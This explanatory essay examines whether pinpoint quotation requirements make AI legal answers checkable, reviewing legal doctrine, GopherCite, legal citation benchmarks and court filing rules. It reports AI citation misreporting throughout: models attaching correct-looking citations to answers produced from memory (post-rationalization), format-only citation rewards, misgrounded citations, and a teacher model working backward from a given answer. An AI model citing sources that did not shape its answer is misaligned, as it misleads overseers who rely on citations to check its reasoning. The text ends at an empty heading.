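# Does quoting the law make AI legal reasoning checkable when the law's meaning is contested?

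## What is a quotation requirement meant to let an overseer check?

A quotation requirement is a rule that an AI system must back each legal conclusion with a pinpoint quotation, meaning the exact words it relies on and their location in a statute or judgment. The rule is meant to help an overseer, which is any person, institution or model that must accept, reject or score the answer. The overseer might be a lawyer supervising a research tool, a court receiving a brief, a tenant asking about an eviction notice, or an AI model grading another model's work. Language models sometimes invent sources, and requiring exact words makes an invented source easy to expose. It is much less clear that the requirement makes the legal reasoning checkable, since competent judges can read the same sentence and draw different rules from it.

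### Statutes, precedents and courts

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. Its numbered parts, such as sections and articles, are called provisions. In common-law countries, such as the United States and England, court decisions are also a source of law. According to the U.S. Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms*, a precedent is an earlier decision on similar facts and legal issues, and judges generally follow its principles.

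A judgment may run to dozens of pages, but the only binding part is the holding, roughly the ruling on a point of law that the court needed to decide the case. The rest is dictum (plural dicta). Legal Theory Blog's *Legal Theory Lexicon* (2003) sets out the traditional doctrine that later courts must follow the holding, while dicta can only persuade. Courts do not label their sentences as holding or dictum, as Linna and Linna note in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), so the reader has to work out which is which.

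That takes judgment about which facts mattered. In a case about a car accident, the driver's speed may be part of the holding, but the car's color will not be. Legal Theory Blog also describes a rival, "realist" view that the holding is the best prediction of the rule the court will apply next time. On that view, a broad sentence beginning "We hold that" matters a great deal, even if the court could have decided the case on narrower grounds. A careful reader can therefore find both a narrow and a broad holding in one opinion.

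Several judges usually hear an appeal together. If they disagree, the majority decides the case and one of its members writes the majority opinion. A judge who disagrees may write a dissent, and a judge who accepts the result for different reasons may write a concurrence. These opinions all appear under the same case name, but only the majority opinion can serve as binding precedent. If no opinion has majority support, the one with the most votes is a plurality opinion, and its reasoning does not bind later courts, according to U.S. Courts' *Glossary* for the case *U.S. v. Alvarez*.

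The U.S. federal courts of appeals matter here because they disagree with one another in public and in writing. According to U.S. Courts, the country's 94 federal trial courts are grouped into 12 regional circuits, each with its own court of appeals. A thirteenth court of appeals, the Federal Circuit, hears specialized cases, such as those about patents. Judges normally sit in panels of three. A panel's ruling binds the trial courts in its circuit and later panels of the same court of appeals, but not the other circuits. Two circuits can therefore read the same federal statute in opposite ways, and each reading is the law in its own circuit.

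This is one form of judicial split, which is a disagreement on the same legal question between courts or between judges of one court. The Supreme Court can end a split between circuits, and U.S. Courts' *Grove City College v. Bell* glossary lists that among the Court's usual reasons for taking a case. But the courts of appeals handle more than 50,000 cases a year and the Supreme Court hears argument in fewer than 100, so plenty of disagreements have to wait.

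### How a language model comes to quote a statute

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. Given only a legal question, it composes an answer from patterns in what it learned, and it can produce a plausible name for a case that does not exist. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. A search component finds the extracts that seem most relevant in a database of statutes and judgments and passes them to the model with the question. The model then writes its answer from those extracts.

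Linna and Linna treat retrieval as the foundation for grounding a model's answers in real sources, and they expect it to reduce invented material but not eliminate it. They also warn that common search methods rank documents by how similar their meaning is to the question, which is not the same as legal relevance. In *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI*, Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025) give the example of a case that closely matches the query but is useless because a later decision in the same jurisdiction overruled it.

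Developers can also change the model itself through reinforcement learning. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a proposal for training legal AI, describes this as rewarding outputs that meet an objective and penalizing those that do not. The paper recommends a variant called group relative policy optimization, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and a scoring program rates each one. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. The model therefore gets better at whatever the score measures, such as the format of citations.

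### Why overseers want the exact words

Most overseers cannot redo the research. Koenecke and colleagues contrast legal advice with a list of the best restaurants in town, which a user can test against experience. A member of the public has neither the experience nor the training to judge whether a legal answer is plausible. A lawyer has the training, but a busy lawyer who turned to AI to save time may not spend the saved time checking. Koenecke and colleagues identify three difficulties in legal AI: getting usable documents, labeling them, and verifying what the system produces. They rank verification as the hardest and most important.

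A pinpoint quotation makes checking easier. The overseer can search for the quoted sentence instead of reading a forty-page judgment to see whether it is there. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, gave this reason for building GopherCite, an early question-answering system from the AI company DeepMind. Earlier systems had supported an answer by linking to a whole web page. GopherCite supplied a short extract so that a human rater could judge faster and more precisely whether the evidence supported the claim.

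GopherCite also shows how a developer can guarantee exact quotations rather than only ask for them. The system ran a Google search, gave the results to the model, and had it write a claim, the title of a document and a quotation from that document. While the model wrote the quotation, the software allowed only word sequences that appeared in the retrieved document. Without that constraint, the largest model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time after a short round of training.

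Human raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. To count as support, the quotation had to convince them that the whole answer was true, without help from anything else they knew. Answers passed both tests for 80% of questions that asked for a fact and 67% of questions that asked for an explanation. Menick and colleagues nonetheless warned that "not all claims supported by evidence are true," because the model could pick a misleading passage from a respectable source.

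### Where the requirement can sit

The simplest way to require quotations is through the prompt, where a user can tell the system to quote every provision it relies on and give the section number. This guarantees little, since a model can invent a quotation and present it in the same format as a real one. A product feature is stronger because the developer can build the requirement into the software, as in GopherCite, or restrict the tool to fetching passages from a fixed set of sources.

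In 2026 several courts addressed AI through their filing rules. The Florida Supreme Court issued a rule on AI hallucinations in filings (Rabb, *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*, 2026). Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's state judges now require lawyers, and people who represent themselves, to independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence produced by generative AI. Offenders risk sanctions that end their case. In November the Tenth Circuit, a federal court of appeals, made human review mandatory for every filing that uses AI (Henderson, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, 2026). The Connecticut and Tenth Circuit rules require filers to verify, which is not quite the same as requiring them to quote. But a court would put a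 quotation requirement in its filing rules, and a filer who already has the exact words and their location can verify them quickly.

The last place for a quotation requirement is the training reward. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) includes a reward component that is 1 if all statute citations follow the standard format and 0 if they do not or are missing. A correctly formatted citation to an irrelevant statute would earn the full point. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) goes further by having a second language model score each answer on several criteria, including whether the article numbers and their content match the official texts.

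The most instructive design is Thai. *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025) rewards citations in three stages, and an answer must pass each stage before it can score on the next:

- up to 1 point for following the required format;
- up to 0.5 for citing only law that the search component actually supplied;
- up to 1 for citing the correct sections, on a measure (the F1 score) that drops both when the model cites a wrong section and when it leaves out a right one.

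The final stage needs an answer key. Somebody has to have decided beforehand which sections are the right ones.

### Five questions

An overseer who wanted to check a legal answer completely would have to settle five things:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it contain the quoted words?
3. Do those words have legal force, in this court and for events at this date?
4. What do they mean?
5. Do the facts of the case fall under them?

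A quotation check tests whether the source exists and contains the quoted words. It requires no legal knowledge, so a clerk or a simple program with access to the right database can do it.

Genuine words can still lack legal force. The legislature may have repealed the provision, or amended it after the events in dispute, and the court must normally apply the version in force when those events took place. The passage may come from a dissent, from a decision that a higher court has since overruled, or from another circuit. It may be dictum, which LawProse, a legal-writing guide, tells lawyers never to quote without identifying it as dictum. A program that only compares strings of text would pass all of these quotations. A pinpoint quotation still helps because it shows the overseer where to look. She can turn to the page to see whose opinion it is, or use the section number to look up amendments,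 but she cannot look up whether a sentence belongs to the holding.

Questions of meaning and application require a support check, in which a person or model judges whether the quoted words support the conclusion. GopherCite's raters did this. Ordinary literacy is enough to check an answer about a cartoon dog, one of the system's published examples. In law, the person checking needs a view of what the provision means before she can judge whether it supports the conclusion.

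### An easy case

Ordinary literacy is sometimes enough to check an answer in law too. Article I, Section 3 of the US Constitution bars from the Senate anyone who "shall not have attained to the Age of thirty Years". Suppose a 25-year-old asks an AI system whether she could take a Senate seat next month, and it answers no, quoting those words and citing where they appear.

The overseer can finish the whole check in a few minutes by confirming that the quoted words are in the Constitution, that no amendment has changed the age limit, and that 25 is less than 30. The overseer has to supply the meaning of "Thirty Years" and the arithmetic, but any competent reader would supply the same ones, so nothing is lost by leaving them unstated. A quotation requirement works very well for questions of this kind, which are common and include many about deadlines, fees and thresholds.

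Even this provision sets a minimum age without saying when a senator must have reached it. West Virginia elected Rush Holt to the Senate in 1934, when he was 29. His term began in January 1935, but he did not turn thirty until June. Opponents argued that he was ineligible, and quoting the clause exactly could not have settled the dispute. Holt waited until he was thirty to take the oath, and the Senate let him keep the seat.

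Holt's difficulty was a small one about dates, but when a provision is contested, competent lawyers using accepted methods give the words themselves different meanings. Linna and Linna observe that legislatures sometimes invite such disagreement by writing "reasonable" or "fair" and leaving the courts to decide what that requires. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the unplanned disagreement to the need to apply incomplete rules to situations that their drafters did not foresee.

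In such a case, both sides usually cite the same provision, which is in force, and quote it accurately. An overseer's quotation check will pass both answers, and the Thai reward would give them the same score, even though one concludes that the defendant is liable and the other that he is not. The two sides disagree about what the words mean or whether the facts fall under them, and the quotation check doesn't test either question.

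## Which errors does checking a quotation catch?

A citation to a legal source can go wrong in at least four ways:

- The source does not exist. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, describe a Nevada filing that cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". There is no such case.
- The source exists, but somebody has altered or made up the words. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gives the example of a filing that cited a real judgment, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, and quoted two sentences about lawyers' duties that do not appear in it.
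- The words are real but come from the wrong place, such as a dissent or the court's account of one side's position. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found an AI research tool reporting that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life. The court had only described an announcement by the game's maker, who was the defendant.
- The passage is real but does not support the claim. The same tool quoted the words "any part" from a rule about repaying fraudulent loans, and said that a lender who receives the collateral has got part of the loan back. It cited *Robers v. U.S.*, in which the Supreme Court had read that phrase the opposite way.

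A quotation check catches invented sources and altered words. It misses real words taken from the wrong place, although a program can flag some of these if its database records who wrote each part of a judgment. It also misses real passages that don't support the claim, which only a support check can catch.

### How DeepMind trained GopherCite to quote

A developer can prevent invented sources and altered words by forcing the system to quote exactly, as DeepMind did with GopherCite in 2022. Most of GopherCite's training went into the harder problem of choosing a quotation that supported the answer.

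DeepMind started from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Menick and colleagues then repeated a cycle of five steps:

1. The researchers showed Gopher a few sample answers with quotations and had it write tens of thousands more. Paid raters picked out the good ones, which gave about 5,000 training examples.
2. They trained Gopher briefly on those examples, so that it learned the format.
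3. Raters compared pairs of answers to the same question. They marked whether each answer was "plausible" and "supported", and then chose the better one.
4. The researchers used about 33,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model, a smaller language model that predicts which answer a rater would prefer.
5. They used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the earlier model.

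The finished system wrote up to 64 candidate answers to each question and returned the one that the reward model scored highest. The researchers could also set a minimum score, below which the system answered "I don't know". GopherCite scored 80% on factual questions and 67% on explanations, and these figures rose above 90% and 80% respectively when it skipped the 30% of questions with the lowest reward-model scores. The test sets were small (115 and 121 questions), so the original figures have a margin of error of six or seven points.

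An answer could be false even when raters judged that its quotation supported it. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer plausible, supported and false. GopherCite also said that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, based on a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions, raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported but only 22% truthful and informative.

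Menick and colleagues trace part of this problem to the quotation requirement. Hardly anybody publishes a page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so the model has little to quote for the true answer but can support the false one with the company's slogan. *GopherCite*, DeepMind's public announcement of the system (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), suggested letting the model ask whether the user wants the literal truth or the truth within an advertisement. Similarly, if no court has decided a legal question, there may be no sentence to quote that says so.

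The researchers also gave the reward model the quotation without the page around it, because they wanted it to evaluate what a human user would see. This matters more in law than it did for trivia. Judges often set out an argument at length before rejecting it, and a checker that sees only the quotation cannot tell whether a rejection follows.

GopherCite ran one search and supported each answer with one quotation. By early 2024 the large legal publishers were selling tools that search their own databases and attach several citations to an answer. By 2026 researchers were also testing agents, models that can search, open documents and search again before they reach a verdict.

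### Commercial research tools in 2024

LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues tested three of the companies' products: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4, a general-purpose model, without retrieval.

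The researchers preregistered the test by publicly filing their questions before running them, so they could not keep only the ones the tools answered badly. Of the 202 questions, 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, 70 concerned circuit splits, overturned cases and recent developments, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The team ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, regraded 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them.

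The researchers graded whether an answer was correct separately from whether its citations supported it, though the word "hallucination" tends to cover both. An answer was correct if it was accurate and relevant. A correct answer was grounded if its main claims cited valid, relevant authority, ungrounded if they cited nothing, and misgrounded if the cited source did not support them. The researchers' example is the question of whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. An answer that says yes and cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that decided the point, is grounded, but one that says yes and cites *Miranda v. Arizona* is misgrounded. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect, or if it was correct but misgrounded.

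By that definition, the three tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI had the best results, with 65% of its answers both correct and grounded. Westlaw's tool had the highest error rate, at 33%. Its answers were also the longest, averaging about 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more room for a mistake. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to about 60% of the questions because it searched only articles by the publisher's lawyers. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4.

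These figures are for the tools of spring 2024. Westlaw's appeared to run on GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so the range is weak evidence of a current product's error rate. The kinds of error are more useful here. In one answer, Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. Requiring the tool to quote the paragraph would have exposed the error at once, because anyone who searched the rules for it would find nothing.

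In another example, Lexis+ AI said that Missouri law makes it a crime to camp on state land without permission, and cited *Byrd v. State*. In *Byrd*, the Missouri Supreme Court describes that law and then strikes it down. The tool could have quoted the description word for word and passed any quotation check.

### What a program can catch alone

The check needs a database because a model's memory is too unreliable to replace one. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, May 2026) tested 21 models without search tools on about 24,000 items built from 1,000 US judgments. In the hardest tasks, a model read a lawyer's question based on one of the judgments and had to list the cases the court had cited. The best model scored 6.8 out of 100 on these tasks.

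That score overstates the problem a little, because the benchmark counts a relevant case as a miss if the court did not cite it. But the models rarely declined to name an authority. Among answers that scored 40 or less, 20 of the 21 models named a specific one more than 94% of the time. Telling one small model not to guess cut its rate from 100% to 63% but did not make its citations more accurate.

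Chen and colleagues conclude that models are better at checking citations than at recalling them. Their results support this, but most models still did poorly on one of the checking tasks. In that task, the model read a paragraph with a single citation and had to say whether the volume, page or series was wrong. For instance, the researchers changed 973 S.W.2d 485 to 972 S.W.2d 485. A model that called every citation wrong and never supplied a correct one would score 40 out of 100, and 16 of the 21 models scored below 50. A program that looked up the citation in a complete database could do the task easily.

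Altered words are nearly as easy to catch, provided the program has the full text. It only has to compare two strings, allowing for the brackets and ellipses lawyers use to mark small permitted changes. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs, including misquotations made by replacing one or two words with synonyms. OpenAI's GPT-5, working as an agent with search tools, caught 95% of these misquotations. An exact comparison should do better, and it takes almost no computation.

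Databases have gaps, so the check also flags some genuine citations as fake. Liu and colleagues gave their agents CourtListener, a free collection of US judgments. A lookup there found nothing for 132 of the genuine citations in the test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of those as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged fewer, 25%, largely because it also searched elsewhere. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

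Commercial databases such as Westlaw are more complete, but they charge for access, and people without lawyers are the least likely to have it. Canada's free public database, CanLII, covers every Canadian court, and one tribunal there has said that "a simple search" is enough to tell whether a cited case exists. In the United States, by contrast, a failed search in a free database is a reason to look further but does not prove that the case is invented.

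Across all types of planted error, the checkers were useful but unreliable. With search tools, GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, up from 58% without them, but about six in ten of the passages it flagged were fine. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found only 63% of the errors when running the model Opus 4.8, but 76% of the passages it flagged did contain errors.

### Real words from the wrong place

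Some databases store a case's majority opinion, concurrences and dissents separately. A program searching them can report that a quotation comes from a dissent, and an overseer needs no legal training to act on that warning. The program cannot flag a party's argument that the majority opinion repeats, because those words are part of the binding opinion. They sometimes appear several paragraphs after the judge last attributed the argument to the party.

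So a reader has to follow who is speaking, and models are worse at this than at spotting plain contradictions. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of recent decisions from New York's highest court and short claims about what each decision held or did. Some claims were accurate, and others contained a planted error, such as crediting the majority's holding to the dissent or the reverse. The models recognized these swaps as false 86% of the time on average, and two of them did so only 77% of the time. The average was 97% when the error was a changed condition in a rule, such as "admissible regardless of" in place of "admissible if".

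### Real passages that do not support the claim

In Demir and Canbaz's study, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, labeled 97% of 3,396 claims correctly, but it had also helped to build the dataset, which may have raised its score. Across all seven models, the models wrongly accepted as supported only 4% of the claims that the decision contradicted, but 15% of those with a detail the decision did not contain.

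One of the hardest claims described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision mentions only a violation of section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law, without describing the offense. Most models marked the claim as supported, evidently relying on outside knowledge of what the section prohibits. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because the words are not in the decision. Many lawyers would make the same connection and see nothing wrong with it. Whether the decision supports the claim depends on how much outside knowledge the checker may use, and a quotation requirement does not settle that.

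Verma gave each model a legal proposition and the text of the page cited for it, and asked whether the page supported the proposition. When he substituted a page from an unrelated case, the fourteen model configurations caught 93–100% of the errors. They did worse when he substituted another page of the same case, catching 37–61% of the errors in court opinions and 52–83% in lawyers' briefs. The models tended to accept a page because it dealt with the right topic. More reasoning helped, but GPT-5.4 on a high reasoning setting still missed 40% of the wrong pages in court opinions.

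Here too, the model that caught more errors also wrongly flagged more valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only 4% of the valid citations in court opinions and caught 37% of the wrong pages. GPT-4o caught 61% but wrongly flagged 35% of the valid citations. Some of the "wrong" pages may have given partial support, since three legal analysts who checked a sample agreed with Verma's labels 84–88% of the time. The analysts also disagreed with one another on two of the ten citations from briefs that all three labeled. That is a tiny sample, but these were ordinary citations that nobody had chosen for being controversial.

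Sometimes no available passage supports the claim, and the system should report that. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested whether models do this. Each of its 5,314 items contained an extract from a judgment that cites an earlier case, with the court's short summary of the earlier holding removed. The model had to pick the missing summary from five candidates or answer that none was right. In 1,670 items, Demir had replaced the correct summary with a similar one from a different case, so "none" was the right answer.

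The six ordinary language models in the test picked a holding anyway in 38–86% of those items. Every candidate was a real holding, so checking the quotation would have caught none of these mistakes.

Demir also tested four decision models, a type of system that appeared in September 2026 and gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the items where none was right, and answered "none" in 26% of the items where the right holding was among the options. Combining a decision model with a text-writing model worked better. When Demir accepted an answer from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a decision model agreed with it, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of items, but the share of items sent needlessly to a human reviewer rose from 3% to about 13%.

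This test was harder than a real support check in one respect, because the models had to infer the cited case's holding from the extract without access to the case itself. Demir also used mostly small, cheap models at their lowest reasoning settings. A leading model given the whole judgment should make fewer of these mistakes.

### What courts ask filers to verify

Courts have mostly responded by making whoever signs a filing responsible for checking it, as Connecticut and the Tenth Circuit do. Demir reports two further proposals, neither final as of October 2026. In June, the Texas Supreme Court preliminarily approved a rule under which anyone who signs a filing represents that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. California already requires its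 courts to adopt policies on their own use of generative AI, and those policies must address hallucinated output.

The wording of these rules affects which errors they cover. The Texas proposal is aimed at fabrication, so a filer could meet much of it with a quotation check. A lawyer who misreads a genuine quotation has not obviously fabricated anything. California's word "accurate" could cover more, depending on how the courts read it. Judges already expect more than either text states. Demir cites a 2025 California appeal, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, for the position that lawyers must read and verify every authority they cite, wherever they found it. In practice, this makes the lawyer responsible for the support check.

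A public tracker that Demir cites listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 19, 2026, including 1,264 from that year. In 933 of the 2,203, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support. A quotation requirement might have prevented some of these errors, because a filer who has to find the supporting words may discover that there are none. It would not have stopped a filer who mistook a sentence on the right topic for support, as the models in Verma's test often did.

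## Does the quoted provision show why the AI reached its answer?

Suppose a tenant asks an AI system how much notice her landlord must give. The system answers thirty days and accurately quotes the section of the housing code that supports this answer. But it may have produced "thirty days" from what it learned in training and attached the section afterwards. If the legislature had changed the period to sixty days last month, the system might still have answered thirty.

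A stated reason is faithful if it played a part in producing the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to citations in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also causally influenced the statement. When a model answers from memory and then attaches a document that seems to agree, the paper calls this post-rationalization. A careful reader can catch an incorrect citation by checking the source, but a post-rationalized citation may be correct, and then the reader can't distinguish it from a faithful one.

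### How the citation can come after the answer

A model with a search component can draw on the documents it retrieves or on what it learned in training. If both give the same answer, a reader can't tell from the output which one the model used. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It might cite a document that states this, or one that only praises Berlin's nightlife.

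Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied what triggers a citation in one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied pieces of the model's internal activity from one run into the other to see which pieces switched the citation on or off. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less than they had expected. They conclude that a matching process running alongside the answering process can produce the citation. The study tested only one model on one-fact questions, and larger models may work differently.

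Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but the decision may still come before the reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's internal activity whether it would use a software tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Altering that activity to push the decision the other way flipped the model's behavior in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning then often justified the new decision.

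How well a model's written reasoning reflects the way it reached its answer seems to depend on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. On easy questions that mainly required recall, they could read the final answer from the model's internal activity long before the written reasoning revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the written reasoning tracked the internal activity much more closely, especially in DeepSeek-R1. If law is similar, written reasoning is more likely to be for show when the question is about a filing deadline than when it is a hard question of interpretation.

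### How often it happens

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to cite documents. It answered questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers took a few words that the model had supported with a citation, pasted them onto the end of a different document, and asked again. The model shouldn't cite a document for words pasted in out of context. It cited the altered document 12% of the time when that document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

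Those last two figures are probably too high as a general estimate. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control that measured how often the model cites the document with nothing pasted into it. For documents already cited elsewhere in the answer, the control rate was 100% if any citation counted, so a raw rate for that group shows very little. For relevant but uncited documents, the control rate was zero, and pasting in the words drew the citation in 9–15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 2.9% on a set of web texts.

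In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead. They acknowledge that this change could be innocent, since the cartoon passage now did contain the answer.

They also tested three models that other developers had trained from the same base by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the base model, and one did slightly worse on the web texts. Similarly, the Thai reward for citing the correct sections gives an answer points whether or not those sections affected the verdict.

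Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used a more direct test in *Cited but Unused*. They changed a fact, typically a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If a model still gave the old date, it had answered from memory rather than from the passages. Across six open models with up to 15 billion parameters, 1.2–15.7% of the claims came from memory. The rate depended on how implausible the new date was. For one model, it rose from 4.6% when the date moved by a few years to 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. The largest model often did better by reporting the date in the passage and adding that it looked wrong.

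The four larger models attached citations to 89–100% of the claims that came from memory, about as often as they did for other claims. An automated support checker did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart, even though the researchers had edited the passages so that they contradicted the claims from memory. Searching an edited passage for the date would have exposed the mismatch. Normally, though, the passage agrees with a correct memory, so the same search would not show that the claim came from memory.

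### Right answers and right provisions

In *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, Liao (2026) tested whether AI models that answer legal questions correctly also cite the right provision. The test used 238 four-option questions from Taiwan's 2022 and 2025 bar examinations, 118 on civil law and 120 on criminal law. For each question, Liao had the correct answer and the governing provision, taken from two commercial solution manuals and checked against the official database. Four models answered every question five times, with step-by-step reasoning and without a search tool. The prompt didn't ask for citations, but most answers included them. A program recorded whether each answer was correct and whether it cited the governing provision at least once.

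The table gives percentages of each model's responses. "Missed" covers responses that cited no provision or only other provisions.

| Field and model | Answer right, provision cited | Answer right, provision missed | Answer wrong, provision cited | Answer wrong, provision missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil: Gemma-4-31B | 8.2 | 63.1 | 2.7 | 26.0 |
| Civil: Llama-3.3-70B | 2.0 | 40.5 | 5.6 | 51.9 |
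| Civil: GPT-4o-mini | 4.4 | 32.7 | 3.7 | 59.2 |
| Civil: Qwen3.6 Flash | 41.1 | 33.6 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| Criminal: Gemma-4-31B | 21.6 | 42.4 | 15.2 | 20.8 |
| Criminal: Llama-3.3-70B | 18.5 | 27.5 | 21.7 | 32.3 |
| Criminal: GPT-4o-mini | 17.5 | 27.0 | 20.0 | 35.5 |
| Criminal: Qwen3.6 Flash | 44.8 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 10.2 |

On civil-law questions, Gemma chose the right answer 71% of the time but cited the governing provision in only about one in nine of those right answers. Some of the others cited no provision at all, but depending on the model and field, 18–41% of all responses were right and cited only other provisions. On one civil-law question, Gemma gave the right answer in all five runs without ever citing Article 1146, which governs it. It cited other provisions 15 times, and most pairs of runs had no provision in common. If an answer stays the same while the cited provisions change,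 it probably doesn't come from those provisions.

In criminal law, whether an answer cited the governing provision was almost unrelated to whether it was right. Llama cited the provision in 40% of both its right and wrong answers, while Gemma cited it in 34% of its right answers and 42% of its wrong ones. An overseer who saw the correct article number would have learned almost nothing about whether to trust the conclusion.

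Liao then reran the civil-law questions with an added sentence in the prompt allowing the model to reason without naming an article if it was unsure of the number. In Gemma, Llama and GPT-4o-mini, the share of responses citing an article fell from 71–90% to about 5%, and accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points. Qwen, which was much better than the others at naming the right provision when asked directly, had its citation rate fall from 96% to 57% and its accuracy fall by 2.3 points. The other three models evidently did not depend on the article numbers, but they may still have depended on the legal rules. Of the responses that no longer named an article, 86% still mentioned the law in general terms, such as "under the Civil Code", and a model could apply a rule without recalling its number.

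The audit has other limits. Multiple-choice questions let a model eliminate options without finding the governing rule. GPT-4o-mini answered 37% of the civil-law questions correctly, and guessing would get 25%, so some of its right answers were probably luck. Liao's program also counted a legally relevant alternative provision as a miss. Most of the models were small or old even when the audit appeared in August 2026. A leading model with a statute database should find the governing provision far more often, but finding it wouldn't show that the answer depended on it. Liao makes no claim about what caused the answers.

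### Changing the law and watching the verdict

A better way to test whether an answer depends on the quoted provision is to change the provision and see whether the answer changes. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested seven open models this way. In one task, they kept the facts of a human rights case the same and asked whether Article 8 (private and family life) had been violated, then whether Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment) had. Across all tasks, the models named the correct authority in 67–100% of answers when told to name one, but switching between these two articles changed the verdict in only 31–59% of cases.

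That gap is hard to interpret, because a state can violate both articles or neither, and then the verdict should stay the same. In a separate contract task, Sadhu and colleagues isolated twelve cases per model where the right answer did change, and the models' answers changed in 50–67% of them. Some of the failures may be ordinary mistakes about one of the two contract terms, and swapping the authority also changes the question. With samples this small, the study is suggestive at best.

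Thai court decisions allow a cleaner comparison, because the question stays the same and only the text of the law differs. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 13 open models the sections the court had relied on, either as they stood at the time of the decision or as they stand now. Where the legislature had since repealed a section, so that the current law had no text to show, providing the old text improved the models' reasoning more than it changed their verdicts. Agreement with the court rose from 53.9% of answers without the old text to 58.4% with it, while the average score of the agreeing answers on the Thai bar's marking scheme rose from 3.88 to 4.83 out of 10.

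For amended sections, agreement rose by just 1.6 points, but many of those amendments changed only the wording, so the verdict should not have changed. Models do sometimes follow the text. In one case, a woman claimed her dead sister's old-age payment from the social security fund. A model given the law in force rejected the claim, as the court had, but accepted it when given a later version that added siblings to the list of heirs.

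The strongest models benefit least from access to the text. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.78 out of 10 with a search tool and 7.40 from memory alone. Strong recall helps accuracy, but it makes a quotation weaker evidence of where the answer came from, because the model could often give the same answer without the passage it quotes.

Training can tie the reasons more closely to the outcome. *JPO* (2026) describes a method for training models to predict criminal judgments. Its developers changed relevant facts and measured how often the cited article, charge or sentence changed in the direction the law requires. With their method, it did so 83% of the time, against 61% after conventional fine-tuning and 43% with no legal training. The training examples needed care because the teacher model that generated them was given the correct judgment, and in early experiments it had worked backward from that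 judgment.

### Does it matter if the argument is sound?

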